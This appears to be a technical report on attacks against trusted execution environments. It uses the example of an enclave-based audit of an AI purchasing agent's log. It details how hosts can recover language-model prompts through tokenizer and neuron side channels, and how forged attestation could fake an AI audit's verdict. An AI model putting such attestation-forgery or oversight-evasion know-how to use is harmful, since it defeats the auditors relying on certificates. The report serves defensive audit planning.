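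The host can also use a timer to interrupt an enclave after each instruction, a technique called single-stepping. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that it works reliably on SEV-SNP and used it in an attack on Linux's disk encryption. Intel built a defence into TDX, but researchers have overcome it twice. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, describes a flaw in the check meant to detect single-stepping. Intel replaced the check, but *TDXploit* (2025) then made single-stepping work again, with an accuracy above 99.99%.

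Hornetz and colleagues report that each step of the revived attack takes about 3.7 milliseconds. If the counting program needed 20 instructions per record, stepping through the whole scan would take more than 20 hours, and the auditor would notice the delay. A host that stepped through only a short, well-chosen part of the program could go unnoticed. Intel has announced plans to fix the weakness, according to the same paper.

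### Encrypted memory that changes

On older AMD chips, a host can learn something even from encrypted data. SEV-SNP stops the host from writing to an enclave's memory but not from reading the ciphertext. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The ciphertext at an address changes if and only if the plaintext does (*Zebrafix*, 2025).

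The careful scan writes its running count back to memory after every record, but the count changes at only three of the 1,000,000 records, the unapproved payments. A host that pauses the enclave after each record and compares the ciphertext of the count will see it change at those three records, so the scan still reveals where they are.

*Cipherfix* (2022) describes two attacks that use such observations. In a collision attack, the host sees a ciphertext repeat and infers that the underlying value has repeated too. In a dictionary attack, the host collects ciphertexts for values it knows and looks for them later. Researchers have used these methods to extract keys from cryptographic software written to resist timing and access-pattern attacks. *Heracles* (2025) adds that the host can move an enclave's pages to other addresses, where the chip re-encrypts them, also deterministically. This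 gives the host more ciphertexts to compare.

Intel's chips return a fixed pattern when the host tries to read an enclave's memory. AMD added a similar protection, called ciphertext hiding, to its Zen 5 processors. Asad and colleagues write that an enclave can require this protection, so the purchasing audit plan should require it on AMD machines. On an older chip, the program could store the count and the current record's number in the same 16-byte block, so that the ciphertext changes after every record.

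### When a language model reads the log

In the purchasing audit, the host can learn which records a program singled out. When a language model reads the log, the host may be able to recover the log's text.

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens and looks up each one's number in a table. The entries it reads depend on the text, so a host that can observe the lookups can use them to reconstruct the text. Tokenization normally runs on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU, so a GPU enclave doesn't prevent this leak. Hornetz and colleagues observed the lookups in a TDX enclave and tried to reconstruct 500 short questions, each from a single run. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and more than half of the questions were recovered exactly. In a second test with 500 invented customer profiles, the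 attack's output contained the complete credit card details for 79.2% of profiles with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. Suppliers' bank details in the purchasing log would presumably be just as exposed.

An enclave that runs a single audit should be harder to attack this way. The attacker first has to locate the table's entries in memory, which took about six hours and thousands of specially written prompts, and has to start again whenever the program restarts. A host has no obvious way to submit prompts to an audit enclave, but an auditor who hosts it might do so by insisting on a long series of test runs just before the audit. The plan should therefore require a restart after the tests, before the enclave processes the real log.

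Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, found a leak that requires no prompts from the attacker. For any given token, many of a model's internal units, called neurons, are inactive. Some software that runs models on CPUs saves time by not reading the weights of inactive neurons, which makes the pages it reads depend on the text. The attack has three steps:

1. While the enclave loads the model from disk, the host watches the disk reads and new memory pages to work out where each neuron's weights end up.
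2. While the model runs, the host records which of about 100 selected neurons are active for each token.
3. Later, the attacker runs a copy of the model, tries the likeliest next words in order, and keeps the first that produces the recorded pattern.

The attack recovered both prompts and responses almost exactly, scoring above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text similarity where 1 is a perfect match. It slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%, so running time would be a poor way to detect it. The attack fails if the software reads all the weights every time or runs the model entirely on a GPU. The attacker also needs the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open.

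An attacker may not need to control the host. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an ordinary program that uses the cache to spy on a model running on the same computer but not in an enclave. The program identifies tokens from a table lookup at the model's input and works out their order from timing.

Network traffic also leaks information when the audit enclave sends text to a model in a second enclave. Hornetz and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Nasr, who found that someone watching only the network can learn limited information, such as the topic of a conversation, from how long a model takes to respond. If a service sends its reply one token at a time, the packet sizes can also reveal the length of each token. Chatbots stream replies this way so that users can start reading at once, but an audit can wait for the complete reply and pad it to a fixed length. The model's reasoning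 needs a fixed length too. If it wrote 3,000 tokens about a suspicious supplier conversation and 300 about an innocent one, the host could identify the suspicious one from the running time alone.

### Oblivious algorithms

Intel and AMD largely leave it to software developers to prevent these leaks. In its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel calls the observations "architecturally permitted" and says that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack. In *SNPeek* (2026), a response to a toolkit for finding such leaks on SEV-SNP, AMD calls the techniques known and outside the threat model, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Wilke considers avoiding such accesses feasible for a small program but not for all the software in a virtual machine. This favours a short counting program over a standard database for a log audit.

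A program is oblivious if its memory accesses look the same for any log of the same size. The scan described above is oblivious, but it works only if each payment record shows whether the payment was approved. In the purchasing log, approvals are separate records, so the program has to match them with payments. An ordinary program would look up each payment number in a table, which would reveal to the host which entries it used.

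Sorting solves this problem. The program first makes a short entry for each record, containing the payment number, the time, the type of record and anything else the rule needs. It adds blank entries to bring the total to 2²⁰ (1,048,576), then sorts all the entries by payment number and time. Each approval now comes just before the payment it covers. In a final pass, the program tracks whether a human approval has appeared for the current payment number, doing the same arithmetic for every entry.

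The sort has to be oblivious too. A bitonic sort compares pairs of entries in a fixed order that depends only on how many there are. It rewrites both entries after every comparison, whether or not they have changed places. For *n* = 2ᵏ entries, the number of these compare-and-swap steps is

n × k × (k + 1) / 4

With *k* = 20, this comes to about 110 million steps, compared with about one million reads for a scan. At an assumed 50 nanoseconds per step, the sort would take less than six seconds, which is negligible in a quarterly audit. On a chip that exposes ciphertext, the host could still see which swaps changed anything, so each entry would also need to include a number that changes with every write.

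### Oblivious RAM

Sorting doesn't help a program that must choose its next record based on what it has just read. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides such choices by storing the data in a random order and changing that order as the program runs. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main types of ORAM.

Square-root ORAM shuffles *N* records together with √*N* dummies and keeps a small stash of recently used records. For each lookup, the program searches the whole stash. If the record isn't there, the program fetches it from its shuffled position and adds it to the stash. If it is there, the program fetches an unused dummy instead. The host therefore sees one access to a new, random-looking position every time. After √*N* lookups the dummies may run out, and the program has to shuffle everything again with an oblivious sort.

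For the purchasing log, √*N* is 1,000, so one shuffle supports 1,000 lookups. The shuffle takes about 110 million steps, whereas 1,000 full scans would take a billion reads. For fewer than roughly 110 lookups, scanning the whole log each time takes fewer steps.

Tree-based ORAM spreads the work more evenly. It stores the records in a binary tree and assigns each to a random path from the root to a leaf. A lookup reads the record's whole path, about 20 levels for 1,000,000 records, and then moves the record to a new random path. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a well-tuned version made a tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Hornetz and colleagues measured slowdowns of 52 to 369 times for an oblivious token table, but each token still took microseconds. At that speed, looking up the 40 million tokens in the supplier audit would add minutes to a job of more than an hour.

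Lee and colleagues removed most of the delay by keeping several shuffled copies of the tokenizer's tables and reshuffling a used copy in the background while lookups use the others. This works because the tables never change. In a TDX enclave with an H100 GPU, most of the models they tested started replying as quickly with this tokenizer as with an unprotected one, for prompts of the length seen in production. The host could still see the length of the prompt. An agent log doesn't change during an audit either, so the same method should work for lookups in the log, though this requires holding several copies of it in memory.

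### Queries that are expensive to hide

Research databases for enclaves combine these methods. Opaque (2017) runs SQL queries on SGX and uses oblivious sorts to group records and join tables. ObliDB (2019) can store a table as a flat list for full scans or in an ORAM index for single lookups. Both systems can reveal how many records an operation returns unless they pad the result, and the extra work of padding determines which audits are practical.

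Counts, totals and filters over a fixed set of fields take little computation, because each needs one scan and returns one number. Matching payments with approvals takes about a hundred times as many steps, which is still acceptable. Joins need much more computation when any record may match many others. For example, an auditor might want every pair of a supplier conversation and a payment above $10,000 to that supplier. The number of pairs depends on the data, so the program has to produce the maximum possible number. With 10,000 conversations and 2,079 payments, that is about 21 million pairs, which a server can handle, but if all 1,000,000 records could match one another, it would be a trillion.

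An investigator usually reads the results of a keyword search and then searches again. Even if each search scans the whole log, the number of results can reveal to the host what the search found. To hide this, the parties could fix the number of searches and have each return exactly 100 records, adding dummy records when there are fewer matches. A search with more than 100 matches would then leave some out.

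Activity is hardest to hide from the host when the model explores the log freely. Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing is meant to give the firm a record of every request the agent makes, so hiding the requests from the firm would defeat part of its purpose. If a cloud provider ran the whole system, ORAM could hide which records the agent read, but not how many it read or how long it spent processing each one. Hiding those too would require using all 50 permitted requests for every question and spending as long on dummy records as on real ones.

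Having the model read everything may take less computation, and the supplier audit already works this way. With an oblivious tokenizer, a GPU enclave and fixed lengths for the text and the reasoning, the host would learn little beyond the number of conversations. Short conversations would then take as much computation as the longest, so the firm might prefer to sort all conversations into a few length classes and let the host see how many fall into each.

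## Attacks that read enclaves or forge their signatures

Intel and AMD accept that a host can observe which parts of memory an enclave uses, but they promise that the host's software cannot read or change the enclave's memory or get the chip to sign a false report. Researchers have done all three on both vendors' processors, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with a small device attached to the memory.

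### Reading the log and forging the answer

An attack that reads an enclave's memory would mainly tempt an auditor or a cloud provider's employee. A firm that hosts the purchasing audit itself would rather forge the answer, and it could turn the 3 into a 0 in three ways:

- It steals a chip's signing key. It can then sign any report on an ordinary computer, without running an enclave at all.
- It gets a genuine chip to sign a false measurement. The firm loads a program that always answers 0, and the report identifies it as the agreed counting program.
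- It changes the memory of the agreed program during the run, for example by setting the count to 0 just before the enclave writes the certificate.

If the measurement itself is false, nothing else in the certificate will reveal that the firm substituted a program.

An attacker who reads an enclave's data may find a signing key and use it to forge signatures. Forging can also let an attacker read data. In the purchasing audit, a dishonest cloud employee who could forge the enclave's first report would put their own key in it. The firm would then send them a log they could decrypt without breaking into any enclave.

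### Leaks from Intel's early enclaves

Processors save time by starting instructions before checking that the program is allowed to execute them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache and other internal storage. Transient-execution attacks recover data from these traces.

Foreshadow, published in 2018, used this method to read data from SGX enclaves on Intel's Core processors. Intel's own attestation software also ran in an enclave, so the researchers obtained attestation keys and could sign reports for enclaves that did not exist. Intel released patches, but in 2020 SGAxe extracted attestation keys from machines that had all the available patches and that Intel's attestation service still accepted as trustworthy.

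Downfall, an attack published in 2023, could steal data from SGX enclaves and ordinary programs by reading storage that programs on the same processor core share. It affected Intel processors from the sixth to the eleventh generation. Intel patched it, but the patch slowed some programs by up to 50%.

None of these attacks needed special equipment. An attacker only had to run software on the same machine, which a host can always do.

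### Attacks on AMD's internal network

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. It includes a separate security processor that runs firmware signed by AMD. When the machine starts, the security processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. The hardware checks this table to stop the host from writing to an enclave's memory.

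The BIOS, the start-up software supplied with the motherboard, is the weak point because it sets some of the network's routing rules. AMD claims security even if the BIOS and the hypervisor are malicious, so the security processor has to protect itself against a network that an attacker may have configured. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already corrupted the ownership table during start-up on all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP (Zen 3, 4 and 5). Four attacks published in 2026 exploited other gaps.

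In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misdirect the security processor's writes so they never reach the table. Start-up finishes without an error, but the table keeps the contents the host gave it. They trace this to two faults. The security processor did not check that the BIOS had locked the routing settings, and the network applied the wrong rules to the security processor's writes.

In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) redirect the writes to a protected part of the network's settings. The hypervisor isn't allowed to change these settings, so the attack makes the security processor, which is allowed to, change them instead. The researchers used this to switch off a protection that keeps other devices out of the enclave's memory.

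*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor ignore newer data held in the main processor's caches, without changing the routing. The two processors then work from different versions of the same memory, which lets the host replace information about an enclave that only the security processor should be able to write.

*Mior* (2026) also exploits the routing, sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes the security processor reads the values back to check them, so it used a graphics card, which could return the expected values.

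All four attacks let the host switch on debugging for someone else's virtual machine. In debug mode, the host can ask the security processor to decrypt or change the machine's memory. An attestation report shows whether debugging is allowed, but the host can wait until the owner has checked the report before switching debugging on. Each attempt by Schlüter and colleagues had a 50% chance of success, and they could retry without the victim noticing. In 1,006 experiments, they needed 1.97 attempts on average, which took 1.59 milliseconds.

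Reading and writing memory with Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, which puts the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. All the attempts were on one processor, so they show that the attack is reliable on that chip but are only weak evidence of its reliability on others.

In a separate test, the Mior team forged reports by copying the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The malicious machine's reports then described the harmless software. Schlüter and colleagues did the same with Fabricked, and it worked every time. In both cases, the measurement was false even though the chip and its signing key were genuine.

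Vendors' severity scores can understate how much an attack matters for an audit. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10. The score counts a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers used the flaw to read memory. AMD (2026) rated one of the two flaws behind BreakFAST at 8.5.

### StackWarp and Skyfall

Two other software attacks on AMD's enclaves work without the internal network. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented setting that affects how the processor tracks a program's stack, the area of memory that holds its working values and the addresses it should return to. The host can change this setting at the right moment to make a program in an enclave use the wrong values or continue in the wrong place.

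StackWarp does not expose decrypted memory to the host, but it can make a program malfunction in ways that reveal its secrets. Zhang and colleagues used it to recover a private key, bypass password checks, and run code with the highest privileges inside the virtual machine. In the purchasing audit, a host might be able to make the program skip the instruction that adds to the count. The measurement would still be correct because the program itself would not have changed.

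The attack needs simultaneous multithreading, a feature that lets two programs share a processor core, because the host runs its code on the same core as the enclave's. AMD's reports show whether the feature is on, so an audit plan can require the host to switch it off.

*SKYFALL* describes a transient-execution attack that reads data from a virtual machine. The host deliberately makes the machine fail to start after the processor has copied part of the machine's saved state into its cache. The processor then skips its usual clean-up, and the host recovers the data from what remains. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used the attack to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

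The Skyfall team made the test easier by changing the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker could not change the kernel without changing the measurement. But The Hacker News reports that, according to the team, a host could use SEV-Step to advance the machine until the key appeared. Skyfall could expose a key that an enclave uses to sign its answers, but it does not forge attestation reports.

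The table covers the software attacks on SEV-SNP from 2026. Zen 4 server processors went on sale in late 2022, and Zen 5 server processors in late 2024.

| Attack | What the host must control | Reads enclave data | Forges a report | AMD chips | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (Schlüter and colleagues) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Yes | Yes | Zen 5 tested | Patches for server makers in November and December 2025 |
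| *BreakFAST* | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Zen 4 and 5 tested | Accepted the flaw as in scope; advisory in May 2026 |
| *Staleus* | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Zen 4 and 5 tested | Accepted the flaw as in scope and issued an advisory |
| *Mior* | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Yes | Yes | Zen 5 tested | Security firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| StackWarp (Zhang and colleagues) | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Yes, by making programs misbehave | Not shown | Zen 3 to 5 affected | Patches from mid-2025; severity 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the scale |
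| *SKYFALL* | Hypervisor | Yes | No | EPYC server processors tested | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD's optional ciphertext hiding would not have prevented Mior, because the attack gets the security processor to do the decryption. Mior worked in both of the team's tests with the option switched on.

Researchers have not published a matching set of attacks on Intel's TDX, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because it publishes documentation and source code. They could not examine Intel's equivalent checks, which are proprietary and undocumented. They do cite a review in which Google's Project Zero examined the threat of a malicious BIOS to TDX and found no weakness.

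### Encryption that accepts old data

An attacker with physical access can attack the wires between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts everything it sends along them, but the method it uses has a weakness. In simplified form, current server processors from Intel and AMD compute the ciphertext *c* from a secret key *K*, the memory address *a* and the data *d*:

c = E(K, a, d)

None of these inputs changes merely because the enclave writes again, which is what makes the encryption deterministic.

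An attacker who can see the ciphertext can therefore use a dictionary attack to steal keys. Software that uses a cryptographic key often looks up entries in a small table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of the key. The attacker can piece together the whole key by recognising each entry's ciphertext.

Current server processors do not check memory for freshness, which is whether each read returns the latest data written to that address. An attacker who can also interfere with writes can exploit this, because old ciphertext from the same address still decrypts to valid data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare memory without freshness checks to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

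Suppose the purchasing program stores its count in memory as 0, then overwrites it with 1, 2 and 3. If an attacker could make all three writes disappear, the memory would still hold the encrypted 0. The program would read it back without detecting an error and put 0 into a certificate with the correct measurement. In practice, the processor would probably keep such a frequently used number in its cache, so the attacker would have to force it out to memory at the right moments.

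The lack of freshness protection also weakens defences against rollback, because the hash an enclave keeps in memory to detect old files can itself revert to an old value.

A processor could guarantee freshness by including a counter *v* that goes up with every write:

c = E(K, a, v, d)

It would also need to detect changes to the ciphertext and stop the attacker from restoring old counters. One way is to put the counters in a Merkle tree and keep its root inside the chip, as SGX did on personal computers. Each memory access may then require several more, and the counters take up space. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up these protections on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, which made it practical to run large databases and language models in enclaves.

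Intel and AMD partly compensate by restricting what the host's software can do with the ciphertext. *Heracles* recovered passwords, cryptographic keys and parts of the operating system's memory on AMD chips that still let the host's software read it. But these restrictions do not apply to a device connected to the memory wires.

### Devices on the memory wires

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. A passive interposer copies the memory traffic for the attacker to study, and an active one changes it.

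WireTap and Battering RAM, both published in 2025, target servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap is a passive attack that builds a dictionary of ciphertexts to recover an SGX attestation key. The attacker can then sign reports that look like those of a genuine enclave. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts the cost of the whole setup at about $1,000.

Battering RAM is an active attack that costs less than $50. It makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach an enclave's ciphertext through an address that the processor doesn't protect. Wilke describes an earlier attack of this kind that used brief physical access to the memory modules to forge SEV-SNP reports. Processors can check for duplicate addresses at start-up, but Battering RAM creates them only afterwards. Keysight reports that Battering RAM could read and write SGX memory and falsify attestation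 on SEV-SNP.

In October 2025, TEE.fail extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer setup for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their setup can monitor only one of a server's many memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

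Researchers needed only one signing operation to extract the key that certifies a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server's attestation keys. The server had every available update, and Intel's service rated it "UpToDate". With this key, an attacker can create new attestation keys and use them on any computer to sign any SGX or TDX report. The forged reports will pass an auditor's checks because their certificates lead back to Intel's genuine root key.

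On AMD's Zen 5, the researchers extracted signing keys from widely used cryptographic software running inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a device attached to the memory bus. The keys belonged to that software, not to AMD's attestation system. Stealing them would not be enough to forge the purchasing certificate, because the answer is part of the report that the chip signs.

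Better protection for the attestation software would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues showed this by attacking Secret, a blockchain system that keeps its contracts' data in SGX enclaves. Without using the stolen Intel key, they took a private key directly from one of Secret's enclaves, which gave them the master key for the whole network.

### How a stolen CPU key defeats GPU protection

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing without finding a flaw in the GPU, because the system relies on the CPU enclave to attest to the GPU. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's report, then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own. A remote user who checked both reports would have accepted them, even though the work was running without any protection.

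In the supplier audit, a language model looks for conversations in which the purchasing agent misled a supplier. If the firm could forge the enclave's signature, it could use a weaker model, change the prompt, or type in a favourable verdict. The model hash in the certificate would not protect against this, because the firm would choose the hash too.

### DDRop

DDRop, published in September 2026, is an active interposer for DDR5. It makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor, so the old data stays in place. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and design. An attacker can install the device within minutes, and it runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

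De Meulemeester and colleagues used lost writes to corrupt the tables that tell TDX where an enclave's memory is. They demonstrated two results that matter differently to the parties in an audit:

- They switched on debugging in a victim's virtual machine and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and afterwards they could restore the original settings. This works only in TDX's default integrity mode, not in a stronger mode that Intel also offers.
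- They gave a virtual machine of their own the measurement of a trusted one. The chip then signed valid reports containing the false measurement. This works in both modes.

A cloud employee might use the debugging attack to read a customer's log. The false measurement better suits a firm that hosts its own audit, because the firm owns the virtual machine and doesn't have to break into one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop can also replay old encrypted data in SGX and SEV-SNP. The researchers claim to have forged attestation only for TDX.

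| Attack | Cost | Affected technology | Main result | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Forged reports, using a stolen key | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Reading and writing SGX memory; falsified SEV-SNP attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged SGX and TDX reports; keys read from an SEV-SNP machine | Both: out of scope |
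| DDRop (De Meulemeester and colleagues) | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Memory read and reports forged on TDX | Researchers informed both in advance |

### What a dishonest host could do in the purchasing audit

Suppose the firm hosts the purchasing audit on its own Intel server instead of in a cloud, and has a reason to hide three unapproved payments. It controls the BIOS and the hypervisor, and it can open the machine at any time. Every attacker in these experiments needed some combination of the same powers.

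The firm could use an attack like DDRop to give its own program the measurement of the agreed one. The program would copy the query hash, log commitment, time range and nonce into the certificate and report 0, and a genuine chip would sign the certificate. The auditor would find the expected measurement, a fresh nonce, a current firmware version and a valid chain of certificates. Parts for the attack device would cost less than 2% of the smallest payment the audit is meant to detect.

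Sending nightly hashes to the auditor would not prevent this, because a program that always answers 0 doesn't have to read the log. The hashes would still make the firm's lie risky, because if the auditor later had the query run on the same committed log on a trustworthy machine, the answer would be 3.

If the auditor hosts the enclave, the firm has to worry about the secrecy of its log instead. The purchasing count can reveal at most 20 bits, but an auditor who switches on debugging could copy all 1,000,000 records. The limits on the answer would not prevent this, the certificate would still be correct, and the firm might never learn of the theft.

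A cloud provider has less to gain from either kind of attack, but its employees have the necessary access to the machines. An audit hosted by the provider is safer mainly because a dishonest firm or auditor would have to bribe or deceive someone, or hack the provider. The provider's hardware may still have the same flaws as the firm's.

### Laboratory work, patches and guarded machines

Researchers carried out these attacks in laboratories. SecurityWeek wrote that a StackWarp attack was unlikely in the wild because it normally requires privileged control of the server. There seems to be no public report of anyone using the 2026 attacks to steal data or forge a result outside a test.

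Some experiments involved conditions that favoured the attacker. The Skyfall team changed its victim's kernel. Schlüter and colleagues used a motherboard that accepts a modified BIOS, whereas many manufacturers allow only signed versions. They did not test a cloud provider's machines, because providers restrict BIOS changes and a mistake could have made a rented machine unusable.

These conditions would not hinder a firm that runs its own server, since it can buy the same motherboard and take as long as it needs. Discovering such flaws takes rare expertise, and the same few research groups are behind many of the attacks. Repeating an attack takes less expertise. Schlüter and colleagues have published their code, and De Meulemeester and colleagues have released the circuit designs and firmware for DDRop. The lack of known cases is also less reassuring than it would be for ordinary theft, because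 an auditor has nothing to report when a forged certificate passes every check.

Patches are a better response to the software attacks. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for all six in the table. Its advisories for Fabricked and StackWarp list the version numbers that a patched machine should show in its attestation report, so the purchasing auditor can reject an unpatched machine. This check is usually reliable, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software attack that can undermine it by extracting the root secret from an older AMD chip.

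A patch helps only after the host has installed it. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, gave server makers patches between November 26 and December 15, and published its advisory on April 14, 2026. An auditor checking a certificate in October 2025 could not have known about the flaw, but anyone who had discovered it independently could have exploited it. Similarly, the first microcode patches for StackWarp came out in July 2025, six months before the public announcement, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

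Fixes can also be narrow. The Mior team says that its flaw is separate from Fabricked and that the Fabricked patch does not affect it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published five attacks in which a host interfered with AMD's security processor or the table it protects. It would be unwise to plan an audit assuming that Mior is the last. Turning off unnecessary features can reduce exposure, as disabling multithreading does for StackWarp, but an auditor cannot switch off the processor's internal network.

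Attacks on the memory bus may never be patched. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation. AMD has made exceptions when a fix was possible. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) offers patches for a physical attack on the security processor, although it still describes the attack as outside the security claim.

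Locks and cameras at large cloud providers make it harder to install an interposer, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that one short visit is enough. They mention dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. Physical security doesn't stop an administrator from misusing the hypervisor remotely, so the provider also needs to control who can change its software and BIOS.

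Guarding a cloud's servers well also does not prevent someone from stealing a key elsewhere. A firm could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key as in TEE.fail, sign a certificate with the answer 0, and tell the auditor that the certificate came from the cloud. The signature would be valid, and the auditor could detect the lie only by knowing which chips the cloud provider owns.

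## Past audit results after a flaw is disclosed

An auditor may rely on a certificate long after the enclave that produced it has shut down. Suppose a cloud provider's AMD chip signs the purchasing certificate, with the answer 3, on October 12, and the following May researchers publish a flaw in that type of chip. How much the certificate is still worth depends on three questions:

- Did someone use the flaw to forge the certificate in October, before the flaw was public?
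- Could someone forge a certificate today and pass it off as one from October?
- Can anyone now read the log that the enclave processed?

Backdating is a concern for a court or an insurer that first sees the certificate two years later, but not for an auditor who received it on October 12. The fields that Asad and colleagues list for AMD's attestation report include version numbers, a chip identifier and the measurement, but no date. The nonce does not help an outsider date the certificate either, because the firm's own certificate contains a copy of the nonce. If the firm could forge signatures, it could make a second certificate with the same nonce and an answer of 0. The court would then have two certificates that differed only in the answer, and their signatures would not show which was older.

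### TCB recovery at Intel and AMD

Vendors respond to a flaw with TCB recovery, which means fixing the machines and giving verifiers a way to recognise those without the fix. Anati (2016), an Intel engineer, explains in the presentation *TEE* that each updatable part of the TCB has a security version number, which goes up with every security fix. The chip derives new keys from the new number, and its attestation reports reflect the change.

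At Intel, a recovery has four steps:

1. The machine's owner installs the fix. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, some fixes can be loaded while the machine is running, but others need a new BIOS from the manufacturer and a restart.
2. The owner registers the machine with Intel again, unless the fix affects only the TDX software module. Intel then issues a certificate for the machine's new key.
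3. Intel publishes signed data listing the versions that count as up to date.
4. The verifier compares an attestation report with this list and gets a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

Intel began five numbered recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026. Each affected only some processors, but at least one recovery will probably occur during the several years that an auditor keeps a certificate. Older chips may miss later fixes, because Intel stops providing updates to the broad market when a product's servicing period ends and may charge for them after that.

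AMD's advisories give the minimum version that a fixed machine should report, and the verifier has to enforce it. For Fabricked, the attack that corrupts a table of memory ownership, AMD tells verifiers to require version 5 or later of the SEV-SNP firmware on its EPYC 9005 processors. But version numbers don't always reveal a fix. When AMD fixed a flaw in the security processor's firmware, it left the boot-loader version of one processor family unchanged, and a separate bit in the attestation report shows whether the fix is present.

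An AMD report also contains more than one version number. The current version is the firmware that is running, and the committed version is the oldest that the machine will still accept. The reported version determines which key signs the report. AMD requires that

reported ≤ committed ≤ current

so that an operator can try out new firmware before committing to it. The auditor should compare the reported version with AMD's minimum, because it shows which key made the signature.

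### AMD's versioned keys

AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, so that a thief who breaks old firmware cannot sign as a machine with new firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, the paper on extracting a chip's root secret, reconstructs how this works. Versions run from 0 to 255. The chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵥ₋₁ = Hash(sᵥ)

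Here *sᵥ* is the seed for firmware version *v*, and each seed is the hash of the next newer version's seed. Before starting version *v*, the chip hashes the root seed 255 − *v* times to get *sᵥ*, then makes the signing key from it. The boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have their own version number and chain, but one chain is enough to explain the protection.

Suppose the chip signed the purchasing certificate at version 10, and version 11 carries the fix. The two seeds are related by

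s₁₀ = Hash(s₁₁)

Anyone with the seed for version 11 can compute the seed for version 10, then 9, and so on down to 0. AMD uses this to let newer firmware sign as an older version. Computing a newer version's seed from an older one would require reversing the hash, which nobody knows how to do. A thief who exploited the flaw and stole the seed for version 10 can therefore sign reports for versions 0 to 10, but not for version 11.

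This protects audits run after the fix, provided the auditor insists on version 11, but it doesn't help the October certificate. The thief still has the old seed after version 11 is installed and can use it to sign at version 10 years later, and a forged certificate would look exactly like a genuine one. A court that accepts version 10 therefore risks accepting a forgery, and insisting on version 11 would also exclude the genuine October certificate.

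Backdating is sometimes possible without a stolen seed. A dishonest host could leave one machine at version 10 and use an attack like Fabricked to have its chip sign a false measurement today. The machine can't return to firmware older than its committed version, but the host decides when to commit.

### BadFuse

All of this depends on the root seed staying secret, because it is the seed for version 255 and every other seed is derived from it. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how to extract the root seed using only software from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack has two parts, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

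MilanLaunchy lets an attacker run their own code on the security processor. Milan checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware, but not what the firmware decrypts to. The wrong decryption key normally produces garbage, but an attacker can try about four billion keys in a few minutes and find one that turns the first instruction into a jump to their own code. AMD dealt with the underlying flaw in 2021, but a host can reinstall the vulnerable boot loader because Milan doesn't block old versions of it.

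On its own, MilanLaunchy does little damage to attestation. The chip is running its oldest firmware, so it derives only the oldest seed, and AMD's versioned keys still prevent the attacker from signing for a patched version, as intended.

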